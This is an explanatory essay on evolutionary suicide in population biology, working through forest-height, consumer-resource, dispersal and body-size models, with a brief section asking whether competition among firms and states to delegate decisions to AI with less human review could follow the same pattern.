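# Evolutionary suicide and the competition to delegate to AI

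## What evolutionary suicide is and what has to be shown

Evolutionary suicide, which some biologists call Darwinian extinction, is a process in which natural selection spreads a trait through a viable population until the population can no longer persist. The trait spreads because individuals carrying it leave more offspring than their neighbours, and the population can die out without an external cause such as a drought, plague or new predator. Most of what biologists know about the process comes from mathematical models. The same reasoning appears in arguments about people, including the argument that competition is leading firms and states to rely dangerously on artificial intelligence.

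The standard illustration of evolutionary suicide is a forest. Trees compete for light, and a tree that grows a little taller than its neighbors gets more sun and shades them. In the mathematical model of forest growth in *A multiscale theory based on metabolic scaling connects forest dynamics* (2026), taller trees reduce the light that reaches the others, which slows their growth. Because height is an advantage, the average tree gets taller over many generations. But as Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004) describe in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, a taller tree puts energy into its trunk that could have gone into seed, and it may also take longer to mature. As a result, the trees become fewer, or the population loses some of its capacity to grow. They trace the idea that this could end in extinction to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1932), in *The Causes of Evolution*.

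Each tree can gain by growing taller even though all of them end up worse off, as an invented example shows. Suppose every tree in a level stand takes in 100 units of energy a year, uses 30 for wood and has 70 left for seed. A slightly taller newcomer catches 110 units, uses 35 for wood and has 75 left for seed, so its descendants spread. Once every tree is that tall, none shades another, so each takes in 100 units again, still uses 35 for wood and has 65 left. A single tree of the old height would now be shaded by its neighbours and might catch only 90 units, use 30 for wood and have 60 left. A still taller newcomer would gain as much as the first one did, and once its descendants had spread, every tree would have 60 left.

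The trees in a forest would all do better if they could agree to stay short. Richard Dawkins imagined a forest that did this and called it the Forest of Friendship. *Wheat and rice fields are "forests of friendship"*, a post on the agricultural blog agro.biodiver.se, adds that a field of semi-dwarf wheat is a real example. In such a field, breeders and farmers decide which plants win the competition.

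### Darwin's assurance and Haldane's correction

Darwin seems to have ruled this out. In 1859 he wrote that "Natural selection will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself", reasoning that selection works only for the good of each being. Dieckmann and Ferrière quote the sentence as an example of early confidence in adaptation. By the 1872 edition, Darwin had weakened the claim slightly, to "any structure more injurious than beneficial to that being" (Darwin Online).

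The forest example doesn't contradict him. At every step, the taller tree is better off than it would be at its old height among its current neighbours. The mistake is to add up these gains. Each is a gain over the neighbours, so it disappears when they catch up, but the tree still has to spend energy on the extra wood.

Haldane argued that natural selection does not always benefit a species. In a rare and scattered species, he thought, selection makes organisms fitter in their struggle with the environment, because they contend only with other species and inorganic nature. In a dense species the members compete with one another, and the results may be good for the individual "but ultimately disastrous for the species".

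Haldane admitted that his evidence was weaker than his argument. Many fossil lineages grew enormous horns or spines and then died out, and he thought these weapons probably caused some of the extinctions. But that sequence alone doesn't show that the weapons were the cause. He wrote that even for the peacock's tail, proof would require data on the number of offspring and lifespans of long-tailed and short-tailed birds in the wild, which nobody had.

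Haldane had better figures for pollen. Far more grains land on a flower than it has ovules to fertilise, so the grains compete, each growing a tube down towards the ovules. In one cross of evening primroses, the pollen carried two versions of a gene in equal numbers, but the offspring came out 254 to 93 because grains with one version grew their tubes more slowly. He concluded that a gene that greatly speeds up tube growth will spread through a species even if it does moderate harm to the grown plant. The counts support the claim that faster tube growth gives pollen an advantage, but they don't show a species dying out as a result.

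In another of his examples, a plant's petals, scent and nectar probably take more material than the extra pollen it would need if it relied on the wind. But a plant that stopped attracting insects would leave few descendants through its pollen, because insects would already have brought rival pollen to the flowers around it. A single plant therefore cannot escape the extra use of material, even though no escalation is involved.

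### Fitness and population size

In this literature, a trait is any feature that varies between individuals and that offspring tend to inherit, such as adult height. Selection is the change in how common each variant of a trait is when individuals with some variants leave more surviving offspring than individuals with others.

Fitness is a rate of increase that depends on an individual's surroundings, including the rest of its species. The relevant version here is invasion fitness, which the Helsinki mathematician Mats Gyllenberg defines as the long-run growth rate of a rare new type, the mutant, in the environment that the common type, the resident, has created. The mutant can spread if this rate is above zero and dies out if it is below zero. A resident whose numbers hold steady has a rate of zero in its own environment, since each individual on average replaces itself.

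Population size here means the number of individuals a habitat supports once a given type has taken over. Invasion fitness measures how a mutant fares while residents still make up its surroundings, so it does not measure how many mutants the habitat could support after the residents have gone. Selection can therefore favor a mutant with higher invasion fitness even if its spread reduces the population, as in the forest.

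A population can be at risk of extinction even while its average size is growing. In a simple model by Dieckmann and Ferrière, selection increases the average population size but also makes the population fluctuate more and more widely, until its low points are close to zero.

### Suicide, deterioration and collapse

Dieckmann and Ferrière define evolutionary suicide as a series of replacements, each driven by mutation and selection, that takes a population across an extinction boundary, the limit in its traits beyond which it cannot persist. Near this boundary, mutants can arise that live among the residents but could not survive without them. They multiply and displace the residents, which removes the conditions they needed, and then they die out too.

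Selection can also harm a population without itself driving it extinct. In evolutionary deterioration, selection steadily shrinks the population until a run of bad luck or a bad season wipes it out. In evolutionary collapse, the population drops suddenly to a low level, where it survives but is much easier to wipe out. In evolutionary murder, one population's evolution drives another extinct. For example, if a prey species evolves to a size its predator can't handle, the predator may starve while the prey survives.

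By these definitions the forest is a case of deterioration, and Dieckmann and Ferrière present it as one. The difference affects whether selection alone would drive the trees extinct. A sparse stand casts little shade, so the advantage of height may shrink as the trees become fewer, and the decline may stop. But in one model they describe, body size keeps increasing without limit while the population shrinks toward zero without reaching it, so only chance can cause extinction.

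Evolutionary suicide in the strict sense requires the population to collapse suddenly, while it is still dense enough for competition to reward the trait. Gyllenberg concludes that the population goes extinct from a relatively high density. A large and apparently thriving population may therefore be very near the extinction boundary, and counting its members will not show this.

Extinction is usually explained as a failure to adapt. The climate shifts or a new competitor arrives, and the species cannot change fast enough. In evolutionary suicide, the species does adapt, and the adaptation itself causes the extinction, even if the outside world stays the same. The two explanations can overlap, because a changed environment may also trigger selection that drives the species extinct. An extinction that follows a change of climate may therefore be evolutionary suicide, though a failure to adapt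 is normally the first thing to suspect.

Harmful mutations can also build up in a small population and ruin it. Because these mutations lower their carriers' fitness, selection works against them, and they become common only by chance, when the population is small or the harm is slight. Haldane reports a result of the statistician R. A. Fisher that selection stops being effective when the difference in fitness falls below one divided by the number of individuals. That threshold is 1 per cent in a population of a hundred and 0.0001 per cent in a population of a million.

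A suicidal trait does not need luck to spread, because its carriers leave more offspring than non-carriers, so it can take over a population of any size. An observer can check this by comparing carriers with the non-carriers living beside them. If the carriers leave fewer offspring, the process is not evolutionary suicide, even if the population dies out.

### The tragedy of the commons

The tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, resembles evolutionary suicide. Herders share an open pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the milk from it, while the loss of grass falls on everyone's cows. Every herder therefore gains by adding cows, and the pasture ends up bare. In evolutionary suicide, however, the competitors are heritable types that spread by out-reproducing one another. Trees do not choose to grow tall and cannot decide to stop, whereas herders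 can at least talk to one another. Overgrazing may also leave the herders poorer for generations without wiping them out, and many ruined commons settle into a lasting bad state. Evolutionary suicide requires the population itself to die out, so it is a much stronger claim.

### Delegation to AI

Haldane wrote that the adaptations animals need to beat their own kind divert energy from other functions, much as armaments, subsidies and tariffs absorb national wealth that many believe could be better used. He claimed only that such competition between nations is wasteful, whereas the worry about AI is that competition could ruin the competitors.

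Delegation here means handing tasks or decisions to AI systems with less human review than before. For example, a bank delegates when it lets an AI system approve loans that a clerk used to check, but not when it gives the clerk a better calculator.

The competition to delegate to AI could parallel the forest. A firm that drops a layer of review works faster and more cheaply, and it takes customers from firms that keep the layer. Those firms copy it or shrink. Once every firm has dropped the layer, the advantage is gone, and firms face the same pressure to drop the next one. States may face similar pressure in military work, where the slower side can lose. If the review also protected everyone, for instance against an AI failure that spreads from one firm to the rest, each removal strengthens the firm that makes it but leaves the whole group more fragile.

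Whether the competition to delegate to AI resembles evolutionary suicide depends largely on who bears the loss when an AI system goes wrong. An own-failure cost falls on the delegating firm and not its rivals, so competition favours caution as careless firms lose ground to careful ones. A shared hazard harms all competitors, whoever caused it, and a firm gains no edge over the others by taking care to avoid it. If own-failure costs are large, competition may hold delegation back well before any general disaster, and the process would then not resemble evolutionary suicide.

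### Five conditions

Calling a competition evolutionary suicide, whether in a forest or among firms, means making five claims about it, all of which must be true.

1. Types vary and are copied. Seedlings must resemble their parents in height, or the tall trees' success would leave no trace in the next generation. Firms don't breed, so something else, such as imitation or the growth of successful firms, has to do the work of inheritance.

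2. The trait pays its carrier at every step. Evolution by small changes cannot cross a stretch where the next change is a loss, however good the far side might be. The comparison has to be with rivals in the same surroundings at the same time.

3. The spread of the trait damages something that all depend on. In the forest this is light, and through it the supply of seed. Where the damage stays with the carrier, selection simply removes the trait.

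4. There is a boundary beyond which the population fails. Without one, the competition may be wasteful, even miserable, and still go on indefinitely. The story of the trees, as people usually tell it, names no height at which a forest can no longer replace itself.

5. Nothing turns selection back before the boundary. Thinning might do it in the forest, by reducing the shade. A shortage of heritable variation only buys time, Dieckmann and Ferrière argue, as long as mutation keeps supplying more. Biologists have long disputed whether the survival of some groups and the loss of others can hold such traits in check. Human competitors may also see the boundary coming and agree on rules, which no tree can do.

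## Working out where selection leads in one complete model

A mathematical model lets a reader check each of the five conditions by calculation, using adaptive dynamics. Biologists and mathematicians developed this method largely in the 1990s to follow a trait through a long series of small mutations. A population of one resident type first settles at a stable size, and then a single mutant with a slightly different trait appears. If the mutant's descendants multiply in the environment the residents have created, they normally replace the residents. They then settle at a stable population size of their own and create a new environment for the next mutant.

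### Testing a mutant

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Brännström, Johansson and Von Festenberg, 2013) introduces the method with a simple population. Each individual gives birth at a rate b and dies at a rate d × n, where n is the number of individuals, so the death rate rises with crowding. The population stops changing when births equal deaths, at n = b/d. Suppose a mutant appears with a birth rate b′. While it is rare, it doesn't affect crowding, so it dies at the same rate as the residents, which is d × b/d = b. The mutant's line therefore grows at the rate b′ − b.

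This difference is the mutant's invasion fitness. For any trait, f(x′, x) denotes the invasion fitness of a mutant with trait value x′ among residents with trait value x.

The selection gradient, g(x), is the slope of invasion fitness with respect to the mutant's trait, measured where that trait equals the resident's. If the gradient is positive, mutants with slightly more of the trait can invade, and if it is negative, mutants with slightly less can. In the simple population the gradient is 1 at every birth rate, so the birth rate rises without limit.

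Real organisms face a trade-off between producing more offspring and surviving. When Brännström and colleagues add a death rate c(b) that rises with the birth rate b, the gradient becomes 1 minus the slope of c. With c(b) = 0.1 × exp(b), the gradient reaches zero at a birth rate of about 2.3. Evolution stops there because no mutant close to that value can invade.

A mutant that grows in number while rare will not necessarily take over. Diekmann (2004), in *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, warns that there is no general tool for determining what happens once the mutant is common. (Odo Diekmann, a Utrecht mathematician, is not the Ulf Dieckmann of the previous section.) He works through a case where the answer is clear, in which microbes live on one scarce nutrient in a stirred vessel. For two types to coexist at steady numbers, a single nutrient concentration would have to keep both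 populations constant. If one type converts the nutrient into offspring more efficiently than the other, no such concentration exists, and a mutant that successfully invades ends up alone.

Luck also matters, because a line that starts from one individual can easily die out. *Stochastic individual-based models* (Bovier and Kraut, 2026) shows that in a large population, a mutant's chance of getting established is its invasion fitness divided by its birth rate. A mutant with a birth rate of 1 and an invasion fitness of 0.03 has a 3 per cent chance.

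### The speed of evolution

These pieces are enough to work out how fast a trait evolves. Suppose n residents each give birth at a rate b, and a fraction μ of the offspring are mutants. New mutants then appear at a rate μbn. A mutant whose trait differs by a small step h has an invasion fitness of about g(x) × h, so its chance of getting established is g(x) × h/b. If it succeeds, it moves the population's trait by h. Multiplying the three together makes the birth rate cancel and leaves μ × n × g(x) × h². On average only half of all mutations go in the favoured direction, which brings in a factor of one half:

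rate of change of x = ½ × μ × σ² × n(x) × g(x)

Here σ² is the variance of the mutational steps, and n(x) is the steady number of residents with trait x. This is the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics, which Brännström and colleagues credit to a 1996 paper by Dieckmann and Law. Every factor in it except the gradient is positive, so the gradient alone determines the direction of evolution, while the supply of mutants and the size of the population affect only its pace.

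The equation holds only if each contest is over before the next successful mutant arrives. A successful mutant takes over a population of K individuals in a time proportional to the logarithm of K. Bovier and Kraut therefore require the chance of mutation at each birth to be far smaller than 1/(K ln K), which is very roughly one in 14 million for a population of a million. They quote Hans Metz, one of the method's leading proponents, who admits that this separation of time scales "holds good only rather rarely". He argues that the conclusions are often fair approximations anyway, provided one doesn't look too closely.

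Bovier and Kraut's proof requires mutational steps to be small, but not too small. A population's size fluctuates at random by a fraction of roughly one over the square root of K, or 0.1 per cent in a population of a million. If a mutant's advantage is smaller than that, the fluctuations can hide it. The proof also assumes that individuals compete directly with one another, so it doesn't strictly cover the consumers and resource discussed below.

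The method also assumes clonal inheritance, meaning that offspring are copies of a single parent apart from occasional mutations. In a sexual population many trait values are present at once, and Dieckmann and Ferrière point out that this can change both the gradient and the position of the extinction boundary. Some individuals may already be past the boundary and dying, which reduces crowding for the rest, and the population can stay near the boundary for a while. When they tested this in a model with sexual reproduction and ten genes affecting competitive size, selection still carried the trait past the value that the habitat supported best and on to the extinction boundary, so the result doesn't seem to depend on clonal inheritance.

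### Consumers that harvest too well

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, apply the method to consumers that live on a resource which itself has to reproduce, as grazing animals live on grass. Write N for the density of the resource and C for the density of the consumers. Their growth rates per individual are:

resource: aN/(1 + N) − d − DN − sC

consumers: esN − m − MC

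In the line for the resource, aN/(1 + N) is the birth rate, d is a constant death rate, DN is the extra death rate from crowding and sC is the loss to consumers. In the line for the consumers, esN is the birth rate, which is the amount each consumer eats, sN, times the efficiency e with which it turns food into offspring. Consumers die at a basic rate m, and direct competition among them adds MC to that rate. (Parvinen and Dieckmann write D and M as d and m with a tilde.) The consumers' harvesting intensity, s, evolves, but the resource doesn't.

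The resource's birth rate per individual falls towards zero as the resource becomes sparse. This is an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when few others are around, for instance because they have trouble finding mates. Below some density, the resource can't replace its losses and dies out even if nothing eats it.

The values are a = 18, d = 1, D = 8, e = 0.9, m = 0.1 and M = 6, in arbitrary units. With no consumers, the resource settles at a density of 1 if it starts above 0.125 and dies out if it starts below. Consumers can live on it once s exceeds about 0.11.

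When a population harvests at s = 3, setting both growth rates to zero gives a stable state with N about 0.67 and C about 0.29. Both populations return to these densities after a small disturbance. There is also an unstable state at a lower resource density, about 0.15, on the boundary between recovery and extinction. If a shock is large enough to push the system across that boundary, both populations die out.

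Now add a rare mutant with harvesting intensity s′. It finds the same food as the residents and suffers the same competition, so most of the terms cancel when the residents' growth rate, which is zero, is subtracted from its own:

invasion fitness = e(s′ − s)N

For s′ = 3.1 this is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.67, or about 0.06. The mutant's chance of getting established is 0.1/3.1, or about 3 per cent, so most such mutants die out, but eventually one succeeds. The selection gradient is eN, which is positive whenever any resource is left, so harvesting intensity always rises.

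In this model, too, the greedier mutants are certain to take over. The ratio of mutants to residents grows at the rate e(s′ − s)N however common the mutants are, because competition depends on the total density of consumers and so lowers both growth rates equally. This remains true while the resource is collapsing, so selection never begins to favor restrained consumers over the greedy ones living beside them.

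### Finding the boundary

The remaining question is whether some harvesting intensity is too high for the population to survive. In a steady state the consumers' growth rate is zero, so C = (esN − m)/M. Putting this into the resource's growth rate, and setting that to zero too, gives

aN/(1 + N) = B + AN, where A = D + es²/M and B = d − ms/M

Multiplying both sides by 1 + N turns this into a quadratic equation, AN² + (A + B − a)N + B = 0. It has two solutions, the stable state and the unstable one. As s increases they move towards each other, and they merge when a − A − B = 2√(AB), which is the same as

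(√A + √B)² = a

With the values above, this happens at s = 4.283, where A is about 10.75 and B about 0.93. Beyond that point the equation has no real solution, so there is no steady state in which consumers and resource coexist. Mathematicians call a trait value at which the long-run behaviour changes in kind a bifurcation. Parvinen and Dieckmann plot s = 5, where both populations die out from every starting point.

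The table gives values calculated from the model's equations.

| Harvesting intensity s | Resource N, stable state | Consumers C, stable state | Resource N, unstable state | Selection gradient eN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 3.5 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 4.2 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
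| 4.283 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 5 | none | none | none | none |

Over most of the range, consumer density rises as harvesting intensifies. It peaks near s = 3.1, then falls by about 40 per cent before the collapse. Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that such a decline could warn people managing a population, but the warning would be ambiguous because there are still more consumers at the boundary than at s = 1, where the population was in no danger. The gap between the stable and unstable states is more informative because it indicates how large a shock the system can absorb. But measuring it would require locating the unstable state, and a healthy population never stays there.

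The collapse is sudden because of how the resource responds to thinning. Without consumers, its growth rate per individual is zero at a density of 1, rises to a maximum as density falls to 0.5, and returns to zero at 0.125. Down to 0.5, thinning the resource makes the remainder grow faster, which helps offset the heavier harvest. Density drops below 0.5 when s reaches about 3.76, and further thinning then slows growth. The system survives some further increase in s because less food also means fewer consumers. At s = 4.283, a small loss of resource reduces the resource's growth by exactly as much as it reduces the harvest, so any further increase in s causes the collapse.

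Suppose the residents harvest at 4.28, just inside the boundary, and a mutant appears that harvests at 4.30. A population made up only of mutants could not persist, but among the residents the mutant's growth rate is about 0.0055, so its numbers double roughly every 126 units of time. In these equations a mixed population behaves like a uniform one with the average harvesting intensity, and the average passes the boundary at 4.283 when mutants make up only about 16 per cent of the consumers. The stable state then disappears. The residents, still about five-sixths of the consumers, could have persisted indefinitely by themselves, but they die out along with the mutants. In the terms of the previous section, this is evolutionary suicide by the consumers and evolutionary murder of the resource.

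The canonical equation gives the speed of evolution, which is proportional to C × eN and is greatest near s = 2.4. By the time the population reaches the boundary, the speed has dropped to about a quarter of that maximum. Evolution slows because food is scarcer and there are fewer consumers to produce mutants, but it doesn't stop before the boundary.

### Taking away the Allee effect

We can also use the model to find which of its assumptions cause the extinction. Parvinen and Dieckmann find that extinction also occurs without direct competition between consumers, though in a different way. They do not work out what happens without the Allee effect, but this is easy to calculate from the equations.

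Replace the resource's birth rate per individual, aN/(1 + N), with a constant 9. This is the value it has at N = 1, so the resource still settles at 1 when left alone. Nothing changes in the comparison between mutant and resident. Invasion fitness is still e(s′ − s)N, the gradient is still positive and harvesting still rises. But the steady state now has only one solution with both populations present, and it is stable at every harvesting intensity high enough to support consumers at all:

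C = (7.2s − 0.8)/(48 + 0.9s²)

At s = 4.283, where the original population collapses, the population without the Allee effect has a consumer density of about 0.47, which is still rising. The density peaks at 0.54 near s = 7.4 and then declines toward zero without reaching it, falling to 0.35 at s = 20 and 0.08 at s = 100. Without the Allee effect, the same selection on the same trait produces evolutionary deterioration instead of suicide.

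The trait rises because harvesting harder is an advantage, and the Allee effect creates an extinction boundary that the rising trait can reach. Evidence of the advantage alone, however strong, can't tell us whether a population is heading for extinction or only getting poorer.

### Adding a cost of harvesting

Parvinen and Dieckmann name a disadvantage to harvesting as one of the simplest natural safeguards, but don't work out an example. Suppose harvesting harder exposes a consumer to more danger, adding k(s) to its death rate. The selection gradient becomes eN minus the slope of k, so harvesting stops increasing when the extra deaths from harvesting slightly harder cancel the extra offspring.

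A cost proportional to harvesting never does this, however large it is. Let k(s) = qs for some constant q. In a steady state, the residents' births must cover all their deaths, so s(eN − q) = m + MC. The right-hand side is positive, so the selection gradient, eN − q, is positive too. At any steady state, then, consumers that harvest slightly more than the residents do better. With q = 0.02, the boundary moves from 4.283 to about 4.47, and selection still carries the population across it.

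Selection will therefore stop in time only if the disadvantage of a further increase in the trait grows to match the benefit before the trait reaches the boundary. Showing that the trait has some disadvantage for its carrier is not enough to establish this.

Selection for heavier harvesting can stop if the added death rate accelerates with harvesting intensity. With k(s) = 0.1s², doubling the intensity quadruples the added death rate. The gradient is then 0.9N − 0.2s, which reaches zero at s of about 3.5, with N about 0.78 and C about 0.19. Selection favors slightly heavier harvesting below this intensity and slightly lighter harvesting above it, so the population stays there, with the resource well above the density at which thinning begins to slow its growth.

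Even so, selection takes the consumers past the point that is best for the population. With this cost they would be most numerous at s of about 2.8, and going past it lowers their density by about 5 per cent. The loss can be much larger. Brännström and colleagues model migratory birds that compete for a limited number of nesting territories. Birds that arrive early have a better chance of getting a territory but raise fewer chicks, because the weather is still harsh. Selection moves the arrival date earlier until the relative gain in competitive ability equals the relative loss of chicks. As an invented example, suppose that each day's head start improves a bird's competitive ability by about 10 per cent, and that the bell-shaped curve relating chicks to arrival date has a standard deviation of ten days. The birds then end up arriving ten days before the best date, and their population persists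 but is 39 per cent smaller than it could be.

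## When adaptation can and cannot cross the extinction boundary

Without its Allee effect, the consumer and resource model of the previous section produced a slow decline instead of extinction. This difference reflects a general result proved by Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2000) in *Evolutionary Suicide and Evolution of Dispersal in Structured Metapopulations*. Evolutionary suicide requires a sudden loss of viability, meaning that at some trait value the population must lose a steady size that is still well above zero. If the steady size shrinks smoothly to zero as the trait approaches the extinction boundary, selection pushes the trait back. They proved this for a species spread over many patches of habitat, and Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, extended it to a much wider class of models.

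### Why selection turns back at a gradual boundary

Dieckmann and Ferrière give a short version of the proof. Suppose a population is viable when its trait x is above a boundary x_c, and its steady size falls smoothly to zero as x comes down to x_c. Close to the boundary, the growth rate per individual then has the form

growth rate = r[(x − x_c) − N/K]

where N is the population size and r and K are positive constants. Setting this to zero gives a steady size of K(x − x_c), which vanishes at the boundary.

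Now add a rare mutant with trait x′. If the resident trait is exactly at the boundary, there are no residents left, so N is zero and the mutant grows at the rate r(x′ − x_c). If the mutant has the same trait as the residents, its invasion fitness is zero, whatever that trait is. Very near the boundary, a smooth formula for invasion fitness is almost a straight-line one, and only one straight-line formula meets both requirements:

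invasion fitness = r(x′ − x)

This is positive when x′ is greater than x, so mutants can invade only if they are further from the boundary than the residents. Selection therefore leads away from extinction.

This is because a mutant in a nearly empty habitat gains almost nothing by shading others or taking their food. Its success depends on whether its carriers, living almost alone, can produce more offspring than they need to replace themselves. A population made up of such mutants needs the same ability in order to persist.

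A competitive advantage can still move a trait part of the way to the extinction boundary. Suppose r is 1, K is 1,000, and individuals with less of the trait than their neighbours have an advantage that grows with the number of neighbours, so that invasion fitness becomes (1 − 0.005N)(x′ − x). When x is 0.5 above the boundary, the population is 500 and the first factor is −1.5, so selection lowers the trait. When x is 0.2 above the boundary, the population is 200 and the first factor is zero, so evolution stops. Any closer to the boundary, selection would raise the trait.

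The result also helps show which species' evolution contributed to an extinction when two species evolve together. Dieckmann and Ferrière explain that if prey evolve to a size their predators can't handle, and the predators gradually die out, the predators' own evolution cannot have contributed. It worked against the decline, but more and more weakly, because a shrinking population produces fewer mutants.

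### Where viability ends suddenly

In the model that Gyllenberg and colleagues analysed, animals live in a very large number of identical patches. Occasionally a catastrophe kills all the animals in a patch, and dispersers from other patches recolonise it. Some dispersers die on the way, but if no animals dispersed, every patch would eventually be empty for good. The evolving trait is the rate at which animals leave their patch.

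If catastrophes strike all patches equally often and there is no Allee effect, the boundary is gradual. For example, if a small local population grows at a rate of 1, catastrophes come at a rate of 0.4 and 44 per cent of dispersers die, the species can persist at any dispersal rate between zero and 1.35. The flow of immigrants falls to zero at both ends of that range. Near either end, a mutant finds mostly empty patches and does about as well as it would without residents, so selection moves the dispersal rate back towards the middle.

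An Allee effect within the patches makes the boundary sudden, because a few immigrants can no longer restart an empty patch. In this version of the model, making catastrophes less frequent can drive the species extinct. When catastrophes are rare, an individual nearly always does better by staying at home, so dispersal declines. But catastrophes still empty every patch eventually, and too few immigrants then arrive to refill it.

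A sudden boundary is necessary but not sufficient for evolutionary suicide. Gyllenberg and colleagues also studied a version in which small local populations suffer more catastrophes than large ones, which makes the boundary sudden too. When 5 per cent of dispersers die on the way, selection settles on a dispersal rate at which the species persists. At 11 per cent, selection can still settle on such a rate, but if dispersal starts below a certain threshold, selection lowers it until the species goes extinct. At 12 per cent, there is no longer a rate at which selection settles, so dispersal declines from any starting value until the species goes extinct.

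Gyllenberg and Parvinen showed that evolutionary suicide can also occur in a single, unstructured population. In their model, individuals differ in adult body size, x, and larger ones suffer less from competition with smaller ones. Dieckmann and Ferrière give the invasion fitness as

invasion fitness = b(x′)N/(1 + N) − d − α(x − x′)N

Here b is fecundity, which is highest at an intermediate size, and N is the density of the residents. The factor N/(1 + N) is an Allee effect that halves births at a density of 1. Individuals die at a basic rate d, and α measures how much a mutant suffers from each resident, which is less if the mutant is larger. The selection gradient is

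b′(x)N/(1 + N) + βN

where b′(x) is the slope of fecundity and β is the relief from competition that one extra unit of size brings.

For example, suppose fecundity b(x) is 8 − (x − 3)² at size x, d is 1, and α is 1 between individuals of equal size. The population then holds steady at any density N where b(x) × N = (1 + N)². When fecundity is above 4, there are two such densities, one stable and one unstable. They merge at a density of 1 when fecundity is exactly 4, which happens at sizes 1 and 5. No population can persist at sizes below 1 or above 5.

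| Body size x | Stable density N | Selection gradient if β = 3 | Selection gradient if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.83 | 17.5 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 4.79 | 12.7 | 3.1 |
| 4.5 | 3.46 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| 4.9 | 1.85 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Whether β is 1 or 3, the population is densest at body size 3, and its density drops suddenly from 1 to zero at the boundary, size 5. If β is 3, selection increases body size past 3 until it reaches the boundary. If β is 1, evolution stops at a size of about 4.76, where density is about 2.5, because beyond that size the loss of fecundity outweighs the relief from competition.

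If β is zero, larger individuals have no advantage over their neighbours, and selection moves individuals' size to 3, where the population is densest. This illustrates Gyllenberg and Parvinen's finding that evolutionary suicide requires a mutant's success to depend on the residents' trait itself, as well as on general conditions such as crowding. If only crowding matters, a mutant that does better than the residents at their density would also make the population more viable at that density. Gyllenberg and Parvinen show that this rules out evolutionary suicide in a standard class of models in which birth and death rates depend on age and total numbers.

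A population that crosses a sudden boundary doesn't always go extinct. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a similar body-size model by Dercole and colleagues (2002), in which the Allee effect weakens again at very low densities. Body size increases until the dense state disappears, and the population falls to a sparse one. Competition is weaker there, so selection begins to favour smaller bodies. This fall is called evolutionary collapse, and the population recovers only if it survives long enough to evolve back.

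Predators, as well as a shortage of mates, can create an Allee effect. Vitale and Kisdi's *Evolutionary suicide of prey* revisits a model of this by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams (1994). A predator that is busy eating one animal can't attack another, so when prey are plentiful, many predators are occupied and each prey animal is fairly safe. Suppose a prey animal can lower its own risk by spending less time looking for food. As this timidity spreads, predators catch fewer prey, so more predators are free to hunt. This raises the risk for every prey animal and makes still more timidity worthwhile. The prey have fewer young and are in more danger, until there is no longer a density at which their population can hold steady.

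This requires predators that can live on other food. If they depend on this prey alone, their numbers fall as the prey become harder to catch, and Matsuda and Abrams found that evolutionary suicide is then impossible. The predators must also take time to handle what they catch. Vitale and Kisdi show that without handling time there is no Allee effect and no sudden boundary.

### Decline without a boundary

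Matsuda and Abrams published another model in 1994, in which larger individuals compete better but the habitat supports fewer of them. If the competitive advantage is large enough and the loss of numbers mild enough, body size increases and the population shrinks for ever. Gyllenberg and colleagues believe this was the first mathematical demonstration that competition within a species can lead to its extinction, although the population in the equations never reaches zero.

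Suppose each extra unit of size reduces the competition an individual feels by about 18 per cent and the number the habitat can support by about 10 per cent. A slightly larger mutant can then invade at every size. Under these assumptions, a population that starts at 10,000 halves with roughly every 7 units of added size and falls to one after about 92 units. A real population would die out sooner, through an unlucky run of deaths.

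The argument about nearly empty habitats doesn't rule out this decline because the habitat always holds as many individuals as it can support. That number keeps falling, and the population falls only as far as it does, so competition remains as intense as ever.

The outcome is different if the number of individuals the habitat can support reaches zero at some finite size. If the competitive advantage stays the same but the supportable number falls in a straight line from 1,000 at size zero to none at size 100, each further unit of size takes away a larger share of what remains. At size 95 this loss balances the competitive gain, and evolution stops with 50 individuals left. Matsuda and Abrams recognised this limit on their result, and said that selection would not take the population to a finite size at which the supportable number was zero.

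A population of fifty can still die out by chance, and Dieckmann and Ferrière cite a simulation by Mathias and Kisdi (2002) in which a population deteriorating in this way did. By the definitions used here this is evolutionary deterioration, although Matsuda and Abrams called it runaway evolution to self-extinction. The difference matters for prediction because the theorem about sudden boundaries gives a condition to check, whereas Gyllenberg and colleagues doubt that similarly systematic conditions exist for extinctions that depend on chance in a finite population.

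Selection may do little to reduce the risk of extinction by chance. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) simulates populations that can evolve bet-hedging, which means giving up some average growth to reduce risk. The strategies that evolve lie between the one that maximises growth and the one that minimises extinction risk. Larger populations evolve towards maximum growth, and only small ones evolve safer strategies. If this holds more widely, a population is likely to evolve safer strategies only once it is small.

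*A complete classification of Darwinian extinction in ecological interactions* (Webb, 2003) includes both sudden extinctions, in which a viable state disappears at a particular trait value, and gradual ones, in which a population dwindles as its trait increases without limit. Only the sudden ones are evolutionary suicide, so readers have to check which kind a writer means by "Darwinian extinction".

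### When selection favours the most efficient type

A population can evolve to extinction even when selection always increases a single measure of fitness, whoever the residents are. Biologists call such selection optimising. Gyllenberg and Parvinen showed that under optimising selection a population cannot evolve to extinction through the merging of a stable and an unstable steady state, which is what happens in the body-size model. Parvinen and Dieckmann later found that it can do so through growing fluctuations.

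Their first example is the consumer and resource model without direct competition between consumers. The density of the resource, N, is then the only part of the environment that affects a consumer. A consumer with harvesting intensity s just replaces itself when N is 0.111/s, so one that harvests more intensively can survive on less. Each successful mutant lowers the resource to a level at which its predecessors starve. Selection therefore always favours more efficient consumers, and they can become efficient enough to destroy their food supply.

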